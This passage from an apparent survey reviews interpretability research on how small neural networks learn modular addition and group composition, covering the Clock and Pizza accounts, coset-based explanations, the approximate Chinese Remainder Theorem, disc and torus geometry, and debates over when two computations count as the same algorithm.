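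In their account, a full circuit has one neuron for every pair of corners, so three cards need nine neurons. A neuron's output weight is −1 for candidates that move its card to its place and ½ for all others. A neuron is inactive whenever the right answer moves its card to its place, so the right answer never gets a weight of −1 from an active neuron. With the values 2, 0 and −2, the right answer scores 4, two wrong answers score 1 and the other three score −2, whatever the inputs are.

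These scores differ from the characters, which would give all three swaps the same score when the right answer is to leave the cards alone. The difference might explain part of the 15 per cent of logit variance that the characters left unexplained. It also means the circuit can find the right answer without scoring candidates by the exact trace.

Wu and colleagues could also explain why networks prefer the standard representation to standard times sign. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard times sign, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Among the representations of S5, those with smaller ρ-sets appeared more often.

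### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A computer program builds an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly. In this copy, the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program only has to calculate the margin once. It then works out how far the real network's logits could be from the copy's. The real network must be right on any pair where that distance is smaller than the margin.

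Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. In many of these, they found that the neurons did not share a single direction or that some pairs of corners were missing. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier teams described.

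A program that used only the coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute the account, because they had to turn an informal description into a calculation and may have made the calculation too pessimistic. But the result does show that knowing which cosets a neuron responds to leaves much about its weights unspecified. Two teams also reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of network, which is a reason to be cautious about the field's methods.

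### A proof that training finds representations

These studies all examined networks after training. He, Wang and colleagues, much the same team that had studied the race between frequencies in modular addition, analyzed training itself. Their June 2026 paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proves that for any finite group, training from random starting weights leaves each neuron, with probability 1, with one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if that is different).

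The theorem also describes each neuron's remaining weights, which form three matrices of coefficients in the chosen representation, one for each input and one for the output. All three end up with rank one, meaning that each is a single column multiplied by a single row, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the second input's matrix times the first's. Wu and colleagues had observed both patterns in trained networks. But the theorem does not establish that the columns and rows come from a ρ-set, the condition that makes neurons constant on cosets, so it supports the explanation's claims about representations more than its claims about cosets.

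In their proof, He and colleagues define a quantity for each neuron that is large when the neuron's three coefficient matrices agree, and show that training always increases it. Training could stall before this quantity reaches a maximum, for example at a point where a neuron mixes two representations. They prove that such points are either unstable, so that almost every path leaves them, or reachable only from starting weights that have probability zero.

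The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.
- The network trains on the complete table, so there are no unseen pairs.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The weights of each neuron keep a fixed length while it selects a representation, and the network adjusts the size of its outputs only afterwards.
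- The logits are small enough to replace the usual loss with a simpler approximation.

The last assumption leaves a gap because the theorem describes the result of unlimited training, but He and colleagues prove that the approximation stays close to the real loss only for a limited time. Because the network trains on every pair, the proof also cannot explain grokking, which they leave as an open problem.

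The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the neurons together give the right answers. He and colleagues prove that they do for very wide networks on commutative groups where every representation except the trivial one differs from its complex conjugate. This covers addition with an odd modulus but not S5. For other groups they rely on experiments. In one, on a noncommutative group of 21 elements, the network reached full accuracy, and each of the 20 neurons they display settled on one representation and its conjugate.

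In their wide networks trained on shuffles of four cards, more neurons learned representations with larger matrices, because random starting weights contain more of them. Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks, by contrast, used the sign representation in most runs and the largest one in none. The first result counts neurons and the second counts networks, but the contrast suggests that which representations a network learns depends on its design as well as on the group.

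### The symmetries of polygons

The dihedral groups are the most similar to modular addition among groups where the order of combining elements matters. The dihedral group of a regular polygon with n corners contains its n rotations and n reflections. The rotations alone behave exactly like addition modulo n. For odd n, the irreducible representations are the trivial one, a sign representation that is 1 for rotations and −1 for reflections, and a set of 2×2 representations, one for each frequency. The 2×2 representations use the Clock's rotation matrices for the rotations and other matrices for the reflections.

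The seven groups that Chughtai and colleagues studied included the symmetry groups of polygons with 59 and 61 corners. In the networks without attention, the chosen representations explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the embeddings. For the polygon with 59 corners, deleting those representations from the neurons raised the loss to about 12, while keeping only their ρ(ab) terms lowered it from 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The matrix description therefore did better on this test than it did for addition modulo 113.

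In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on six groups, with 20 runs for each. He averaged each neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer and measured how many neurons shared the same strongest representation. On all six groups, this measure reached a fixed threshold earlier than a comparable one computed with the group's members in random order. But a fixed threshold favours whichever measure starts out higher. When both measures had to rise by the same amount from their untrained levels, the advantage disappeared entirely for the symmetry group of the 16-cornered polygon.

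The likely reason is that, for groups where order matters, the measure ignores representations with 1×1 matrices, and the networks trained on this polygon's symmetries had about half of their averaged activity in these. The group has four such representations, which assign 1 or −1 to each symmetry. All but the trivial one divide the group into two cosets, as the sign does for shuffles. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks lacked representations. Sivasankar withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that this kind of agreement between neurons causes grokking.

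Polygons with many corners also raise a difficulty for Wu and colleagues' account. For a polygon with 59 corners, the smallest ρ-set for a 2×2 representation has 59 vectors, so a full circuit would need 59², or 3,481, neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had only 128 neurons without attention and 512 with it, so they must have used a smaller circuit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the S5 networks with missing pairs of corners may approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' neurons approximate an integral. Chughtai and colleagues' networks may do the same. Later work also uses approximation to extend cosets to prime moduli, where exact cosets are of no use.

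## Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm after all?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues propose that all networks combine several circles into one answer using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study what happens on a single circle, where the Clock and the Pizza should differ, and find nearly the same geometry in both. The first claim could hold without the second, because two networks can combine their circles the same way and still use each circle differently.

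### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

The theorem turns one calculation modulo a large number into several calculations modulo smaller ones. It applies when the large number is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13.

Take 50 + 51 (mod 91). Modulo 7, the two numbers are 1 and 2, so their sum is 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10. The answer must therefore belong to two cosets:

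- 3 (mod 7): 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and so on
- 10 (mod 13): 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on

Only one number below 91 belongs to both, and that is 10. It is the right answer, since 50 + 51 = 101 = 10 (mod 91). (The main text of the paper by McCracken and colleagues uses the same two cosets but misprints the 13 as a 3.)

A network could do this with two circles. With a modulus of 91 and a frequency of 13, numbers that differ by 7 land on the same spot, so the circle shows only a number's remainder modulo 7. A circle of frequency 7 shows only the remainder modulo 13.

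McCracken and colleagues first guessed that networks with composite moduli would learn exactly this. Early results looked promising, because the networks seemed to learn frequencies that share a factor with the modulus more often than other frequencies. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that shared no factor, and neurons behaved alike for both kinds of frequency. The team therefore looked for a looser notion of a coset that would cover both kinds and also apply to prime moduli.

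### Giving every neuron the same frequency

Their account starts with what they call a simple neuron, which has a single frequency f. From the two inputs it receives

cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t)

where w = 2πf/n and n is the modulus. Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos w(c − s − t). The neuron therefore responds most strongly when a is s and b is t, and it then adds most to the score of s + t. This is the neuron of Gromov's construction, with a ReLU instead of a square.

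Neurons of different frequencies look quite different when plotted against the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a modulus of 59, the wave of a neuron of frequency 17 rises and falls 17 times. If we list the numbers in steps of 7 instead (0, 7, 14, 21 and so on), the wave rises and falls only once. This is because 17 × 7 = 119 ≡ 1 (mod 59), so each step moves one fifty-ninth of a turn around the neuron's circle.

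In general, the step d is the number that satisfies f × d = 1 (mod n). (If f and n share a factor, we first divide both by it.) Listing the numbers in this order gives each number x the new label fx (mod n), so 7 becomes 1 and 14 becomes 2. The new labels still add correctly. For example, 20 + 50 = 11 (mod 59). Their labels are 45, 24 and 10, and 45 + 24 = 10 (mod 59).

McCracken and colleagues relabelled one neuron from a network without attention, one from Zhong and colleagues' Model A (the Pizza) and one from their Model B (the supposed Clock). The inputs to all three then followed much the same single wave. Relabelling makes neurons of different frequencies comparable, but each frequency needs its own. The different orderings still matter, because they allow several circles to single out one answer.

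### Approximate cosets and their intersection

An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are neighbours on a circle of a given frequency:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

k₁ and k₂ measure how far the run extends on either side of c. The numbers in the run lie close together on the circle, rather than all at one point as in an exact coset.

Model A's three main circles illustrate how such runs identify an answer. Suppose the right answer is 11. The table lists the eleven numbers nearest to it on each circle.

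| Frequency | Step | Numbers nearest to 11 (mod 59) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 35, 42, 49, 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25, 32, 39, 46 |
| 3 | 20 | 29, 49, 10, 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51, 12, 32, 52 |
| 44 | 55 (or −4) | 31, 27, 23, 19, 15, **11**, 7, 3, 58, 54, 50 |

The first two runs have three numbers in common, 11, 32 and 49. Only 11 is also in the third.

A network adds up graded scores from the circles instead of drawing sharp boundaries like these. Nanda and colleagues had already described this constructive interference for the Clock, but the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is new.

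McCracken and colleagues call the general scheme the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. A network uses a small number of frequencies, each with a group of neurons that pick out different approximate cosets containing a + b, and adds up the neurons' outputs. They present this as a template, like breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features the template needs. Earlier papers used "algorithm" for the computation on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. Their first paper therefore does not show that the Clock and the Pizza do the same thing on each circle.

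### How many frequencies are enough

The template does make a prediction about numbers. Suppose a network uses m frequencies, chosen at random, and each adds cos w(a + b − c) to the score of candidate c. The right answer then scores m. McCracken and colleagues ask how large m must be for every wrong answer to trail by more than a fraction δ of that score, with a probability of at least ρ. They arrive at

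m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a modulus of 113, a probability of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 + 4.61 = 14.06 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The result is 5.75, so six of the 56 available frequencies are enough. With a modulus of 4,999 the formula gives 8.84, so nine frequencies out of 2,499 would do. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

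These figures are close to what training produces. For example, Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. The frequencies in trained networks aren't entirely random. Across 100,000 runs with a modulus of 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues explain that such pairs of frequencies tend to favour the same wrong answers.

The formula gives only an estimate. Its derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the gap between the correct answer's logit and those of the wrong answers. It also assumes that every frequency contributes equally for every pair of inputs, as in the Clock's formula. The Pizza's logits shrink when the two inputs are nearly opposite on a circle, so a Pizza network may need one or two more frequencies than the formula gives. The formula estimates how many frequencies are enough, which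 may differ from how many a network learns.

### Tests across depth, design and modulus

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks, using moduli up to 4,999 for networks without attention and up to 4,013 for those with it. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve fitted the counts very closely in every design, including transformers with constant or learned attention. However, the curves don't isolate the effect of the modulus, because the training settings changed along with it. In the networks without attention, weight decay fell from 0.005 at a modulus of 3 to 0.0000005 at 4,999, and the paper's experiments show that such settings can shift the number of frequencies.

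Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer are an exception, because they use every frequency. Giving such a network a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. Weight decay on a shared embedding may explain the effect of the embedding, but it can't explain the effect of the second layer. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number falls.

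Their most demanding test replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted formulas and checked whether the network still worked. For networks without attention, with one to four hidden layers, the formulas contained only waves in a and waves in b. The team trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and a combination passed only if all ten kept 100 per cent accuracy. A large share passed. This is strong evidence that, in networks without attention, the fitted waves in every layer are enough to produce the network's answers.

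The transformers passed the same test only in their first layer. In later layers, some neurons followed waves in a + b, and others mixed these with waves in a alone and in b alone. The fit stayed accurate only when McCracken and colleagues allowed all three kinds of wave. The Clock's identities produce waves in a + b, so deeper transformers do contain the Clock's characteristic quantity before the final layer.

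Some networks departed from the simple neuron in other ways. Narrow networks often had weaker secondary frequencies, which faded as the layers became wider. About a quarter of the runs with a modulus of 91 contained what the paper calls fine-tuning neurons, which combine several related frequencies. In the network the team examined most closely, deleting a whole group of these neurons made little difference to accuracy.

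Deeper networks used fewer frequencies than shallow ones but achieved a lower loss. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that later layers correct some of the first layer's errors by repeating its computation. This is consistent with their finding that simple neurons persist in later layers.

They also address why many successful networks had embeddings that formed looping curves instead of circles, which Zhong and colleagues had left unexplained. In a network with a modulus of 91, plotting two principal components against each other gave a circle whenever they had the same frequency and a loop whenever they had different ones. The loops came from plotting a coordinate of one circle against a coordinate of another. This convincingly explains the loops and suggests that many of the networks Zhong and colleagues excluded used ordinary circles.

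### How much the template rules out

A description that fits every network may do so because it excludes very little. The definition of an approximate coset allows the run to extend as far as the whole circle, and the theorem about neurons depends on this. On a clock face, a neuron that responds most strongly when both inputs are 0 receives 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 for 0 + 5, so it is slightly active even though the right answer, 5, is almost opposite 0. A run centred on 0 that included 5 would contain 11 of the 12 numbers.

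McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. They regard this as a sign of a well-chosen definition, and say it is why they devoted most of the paper to showing that neurons are sinusoidal. But it also means the theorem adds little to that finding. The claim that neurons in later layers are active on combinations of approximate cosets is weaker still. Subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four leaves a single number, so such combinations can describe any pattern.

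The paper's results for composite moduli are also weak tests of the template, because it is compatible with both of them. With a modulus of 66, networks of every design preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and the paper calls this strong evidence for the template. With a modulus of 91, networks showed no such preference over 100,000 runs, and the paper also counts this as support, as a sign that networks treat prime and composite moduli alike.

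The template does exclude some networks, such as one that memorised its answers or one whose neurons followed no regular wave. It also predicts a logarithmic number of frequencies, and one-hot networks with a single hidden layer don't meet that prediction. But a network of ideal Clocks would fit the template about as well as a network of ideal Pizzas.

### A disc or a torus

To address the question the template leaves open, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings of a and b, and the other concatenated them. In each network, they grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU.

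The shape of this input depends on the neurons' offsets. If a neuron has the same offset φ for both numbers, it receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The offset varies from neuron to neuron, but every neuron in the group receives a mixture of the same two numbers, the sums in brackets. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two embedded points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all input pairs, they fill a disc.

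If the two offsets are independent, the neurons receive mixtures of four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the positions of a on one circle and b on another. All the combinations of the two positions form a torus, the surface of a ring-shaped doughnut. The Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, would instead produce a single circle, because attention would already have added the angles and all pairs with the same sum would share one point.

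Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this test to the networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both Model A and Model B, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the group they examined, and the points formed a disc. The network that added its embeddings gave the same result. In the network that concatenated them, four components each explained about 25 per cent, as a torus requires. The disc in Model B is the most striking result in the paper, because Zhong and colleagues had used that network as their example of a Clock.

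### Evidence from many networks

To test how general this was, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more networks with one hidden layer. The appendix gives 703 for each design, although the main text could be read as 703 in total. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. After relabelling, a neuron with equal offsets responds most when a = b, so these pairs show how closely the offsets agree.

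The researchers compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. They located each neuron's response both by its peak and by its centre of mass.

| Designs compared | Distance (peak) | Distance (centre of mass) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention, learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Adding, constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
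| Adding, learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Learned attention, concatenating | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention, concatenating | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Adding, concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 |

(For the first row, a figure caption in the paper gives the slightly smaller values 0.024 and 0.018.)

The two transformers are far closer to each other than either is to the concatenating network. The difference between them is still statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for the peak and p = 0.0084 for the centre of mass). But with 20,000 sampled neurons per design, even a trivial difference would be detectable, so the size of the distance matters more than its significance. The two transformers also trained with different learning rates and weight decay, which might account for some of the difference.

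A related measure counts how many steps each neuron's response lies from the line a = b. Networks that add their embeddings have neurons exactly on that line, while the transformers' neurons are spread around it. The transformers were slightly further from the adding networks (0.77 and 0.75) than from the concatenating ones (0.70 and 0.64) when judged by the centre of mass. The two kinds of transformer therefore resemble each other more reliably than they resemble networks that simply add their embeddings.

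For networks with up to three hidden layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count the pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers trained 100 networks for each design and depth. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the adding networks mostly had the numbers of a disc, while the concatenating networks had those of a torus. From the second layer on, the transformers and adding networks showed either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating networks went directly from a torus to a circle. Transformers with learned attention had fewer discs in their later layers than those with constant attention.

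These counts can't prove that a shape is a disc, since any solid lump has the same numbers. The method also can't reliably detect small holes. Some groups of logits also counted as discs, but every one the team checked by hand was a ring with a small hole. The first-layer result is still informative about the Clock, because angles that attention had already added would form a circle, which has one large loop.

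### Does the Clock occur in trained networks?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They prove that it can't arise if every first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. But the Clock needs a product of the two inputs, which that assumption already excludes. Their conclusion therefore depends on the evidence that neurons receive inputs of this form.

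That evidence has exceptions. The paper's appendix reports that, with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also receive a wave in a + b. The paper describes attention as a weak source of multiplication that supplements the ReLU. Attention seems to do more of the multiplication in some other networks, such as Kim and colleagues' diffusion model and Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where two of the four heads produced waves in a + b. I would therefore limit the conclusion to small transformers like those Zhong and colleagues trained.

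The answer also depends on what "the Clock" means. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues follow Zhong and colleagues in treating it as a claim about what attention produces. Nanda and colleagues, however, attributed much of the multiplication to the ReLU layer, and Yip and colleagues describe the Clock as an algorithm in which that layer multiplies its inputs. A disc at the entrance to the ReLU layer doesn't directly contradict this version. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter account by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues of the same research, takes a milder position. It reports that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the logits.

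Model B remains puzzling. If its neurons received an exact disc, it should be less accurate when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, as the Pizza is. Yet when Zhong and colleagues left Model B with a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the two numbers.

A small wave in a + b might explain this. If its amplitude were one-seventh that of the waves in a and b, it would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance in a neuron's input, so the plot would still look like a disc. But near the centre of the disc, where the other two waves cancel, the small wave could determine the answer. Model B would in effect be a Pizza for most pairs and a Clock for nearly opposite ones. Testing Model B on those nearly opposite pairs with the small wave removed would show whether this explanation is right.

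### The older measures

Zhong and colleagues sorted their networks by gradient symmetricity, which compares how the two inputs affect a logit, and by distance irrelevance, which is low when the logits depend on the difference between the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated both measures for their own networks. They used all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity, while Zhong and colleagues sampled 100.

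On both measures, the adding and concatenating networks fell near opposite extremes. The two kinds of transformer lay between them and overlapped considerably, so neither measure could always distinguish one kind of transformer from the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the measures detect whether neurons have different offsets for a and b, rather than which of two algorithms a network uses.

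The appendix's own figures don't support its further claim that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics. The distance between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the accompanying table labels a very strong difference. Learned attention changes how the inputs affect the logits, even if it leaves the main shape of the first layer's input the same.

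The appendix also reports that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the disc that vector addition produces. The statistic may partly explain this. A network that receives only the sum of two embeddings has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so all the adding networks have the same score. Transformers with constant attention would then be far from them on this scale even if they all scored 0.99, as Model A did, because the distance between two narrow distributions can be large when the difference in behaviour is small.

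### What separate inputs change

The clearest difference that remains is between networks that form a disc and networks that form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that it is not a difference in kind. Adding the coordinates of a torus's two circles turns it into a disc, so the disc is a flattened version of the torus. They suggest that all four designs approximate the same map from the torus to a circle. If a is at (x₁, x₂) and b is at (x₃, x₄), the map gives the point

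(x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

These are the Clock's two identities in different notation. So the paper that denies that the Clock occurs proposes that every network approximates the Clock's central function. The disagreement is about the steps networks use to approximate it.

Flattening the torus also loses information, because it puts every pair of opposite numbers at the centre of the disc, whatever their sum. As a result, the disc networks' logits form a ring in which a point's distance from the centre depends on a − b, while the concatenating networks' logits lie close to a true circle. Zhong and colleagues used these two patterns to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. So the contrast they found is real, but it depends more on whether a network gives its two inputs separate offsets than on whether it has learned attention.

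Independent work by He and colleagues provides partial support, since their networks' logits also kept a factor that depends on a − b. But those networks apply the same weights to both inputs, so we can't tell from them whether a network that could learn different weights for each input would learn equal offsets.

### Work that builds on the new accounts

McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) extend these ideas in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* to groups whose members are lists of numbers, each added modulo the same prime. Such groups have useful cosets even though the modulus is prime. With pairs of numbers modulo 5, for example, all the pairs that begin with 2 form a coset. They report that neurons are active only on coset structures, that the networks' representations form toruses, and that the networks follow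 a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. This supports the 2025 paper's conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. For groups in which order matters, though, the conjecture still relies on Stander and colleagues' work on shuffles, and Wu and colleagues showed that cosets alone leave much about those networks unspecified.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) takes the torus-to-circle map as the learned algorithm and uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will cause wrong answers. Successful attacks concentrated on the frequencies the network used, and an attack on one network worked better on another when the two shared frequencies. Training a network to resist attacks made it use more frequencies. These predictions are useful, but the original Clock and Pizza accounts would lead to much the same ones, since in both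 of them the network also depends on a few frequencies.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a related scheme in the large language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number on several circles, which show its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 6 and 8, it finds the sum on each circle separately. The circle for 100 is imprecise, so it narrows the answer to a run of neighbouring numbers, and the circles for the smaller moduli help to pick out the right one. In the 2025 paper's terms, this would intersect an approximate coset with exact ones. The moduli share factors, unlike those in the classical theorem.

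The model uses the same mechanism for months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, so it doesn't add on a circle of 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the research paper on the same model, tested this by copying internal activity between prompts. Activity from the question about August made the model answer 14 to an unrelated sum. When activity from sums was copied into questions about months, days or other cyclic items, the model gave the corresponding item at least 40 per cent of the time. Goodfire also changed the model's answers by moving its activity around the circles, but had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and describes the account as incomplete. The findings suggest that combining remainders is useful well beyond small networks, but they don't establish whether the model adds on each circle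 by the Clock, the Pizza or some other method.

Later papers also differ in how they describe the small networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task has several algorithmic solutions, then says the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem unifies them all. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which trains a transformer to add in several artificial languages, still says the standard network uses the Clock.

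## When do two computations count as the same algorithm?

The teams that disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms mostly agree on the measurements. Models A and B both get every sum right, their logits behave differently, and the inputs to their first neurons form discs in both models. Zhong and colleagues count two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count one because the networks' representations have equivalent shapes, and McCracken and colleagues count one because all the networks fit a common template. More measurements alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms.

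Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes the strictest and loosest possible standards. Under the strictest, every program is its own algorithm, so two networks with slightly different weights run different algorithms. Under the loosest, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm, so a memorised addition table is the same algorithm as the Clock. Any useful standard lies between these, and Yanofsky calls the choice "really a subjective decision".

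### Marr's levels and strong equivalence

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why; how it represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other; and what physical material carries out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, even though the child uses neurons and the register uses transistors.

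All the networks discussed here compute the same function, and all run on ordinary computer chips. The dispute is therefore entirely about Marr's second question, which can be answered at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues' template describes a network's procedure very broadly, while Yip and colleagues' account of neurons as rectangles under a curve describes it in detail. Marr's scheme provides no way to decide which of these descriptions is the algorithm and which is just a way of carrying it out.

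The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a stricter standard, because a program might reproduce people's answers without reproducing their thinking. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called two processes weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same steps over the same representations. By this stricter standard, the Clock and the Pizza as originally described are different algorithms, because the Clock represents the point for a + b and the Pizza represents a midpoint instead.

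Strong equivalence depends on which operations count as single steps. If multiplication is a single step, the Clock consists of four multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, whichever parts of the network perform them. If the single steps are weighted sums, ReLUs and attention, multiplying with attention and multiplying with ReLUs are different procedures. Nanda and colleagues' transformer apparently did both, so by that standard it would have used two algorithms for the same pair of identities.

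Pylyshyn proposed using reaction times as evidence of the steps people take to solve a problem. If two processes are strongly equivalent, the problems that take one longer should also take the other longer. Reaction times can't distinguish between small networks, because these perform the same number of operations on every input. The closest substitute is how strongly a network favours the right answer, which depends on a − b, the difference between the two inputs, in the Pizza's formula but not in the Clock's.

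### Why there may be no single standard

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, not just compute the same function. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in response that no such definition exists.

One example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away,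 so this version never passes through 12.

Mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm. But one could also call them different algorithms, because they go through different steps, and a child who can't yet divide can still use the subtraction version. Looking at a lower level doesn't resolve the question, because a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes would naturally divide by repeated subtraction, and the first two versions would then be the same program.

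Blass and colleagues also describe chains of small changes that connect very different algorithms. Insertion sort inserts each new item into a growing sorted pile, while mergesort repeatedly combines pairs of sorted piles. One can mix them by splitting 32 exam papers into eight stacks of four, sorting each stack by insertion and then merging the stacks. Stacks of one give pure mergesort, and a single stack of 32 gives pure insertion sort. A small change in stack size hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, but enough such changes turn one method into the other.

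A similar chain connects the Clock's scores to scores like the Pizza's. Take Gromov's squaring neurons, whose waves in a and b have offsets φ₁ and φ₂, and let r be the average of cos(φ₁ − φ₂) over all the neurons. If the offsets are otherwise evenly spread, the score of candidate c is proportional to

(1 + r cos w(a − b)) · cos w(a + b − c)

With r = 0, this is the Clock's formula. With r = 1, opposite points score zero, as in the Pizza. With r = 0.5, they score a third as much as two identical numbers, and with r = 0.99, about half a per cent as much. The formula has no obvious point at which a Clock becomes a Pizza, but Zhong and colleagues found a fairly sharp boundary between the two types when they varied the attention rate, so training may favour the extremes of such a range over intermediate values.

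Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on one's purpose. A large difference in memory use can make them different algorithms to someone programming a small device, while the underlying idea matters more to a mathematician who wants to extend a method to new problems. Writers on neural networks also use different standards. Chughtai and colleagues described their networks as using one algorithm with different irreducible representations, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats the choice of representations as a choice between algorithms. Levine is concerned with safety, because networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. By this finer standard, the networks in Nanda and colleagues' repeat runs learned different algorithms, because they used different frequencies.

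### Matching interventions

The main technical standard in current interpretability research is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for the field, to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to how a network works. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and match each variable to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

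Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation holds if intervening on the network, running it and translating its state gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that.

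A common intervention copies the value of one part of a network from a run on one input into a run on another, as the researchers did when they moved activity between prompts about months and sums in Llama. Suppose a network that adds on a clock face is thought to compute the point for a + b. Copying that point from a run on 8 + 6 into a run on 3 + 4 should change the output from 7 to 2. But a network that computes midpoints would pass the same test if its midpoint were copied.

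Averaging two states distinguishes the methods better. Both 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 equal 2 on a clock face. The Clock represents both sums by the same point, at 60 degrees, so averaging them changes nothing. The Pizza represents them by midpoints at 30 and 210 degrees, on opposite sides of the rim, so their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any particular answer.

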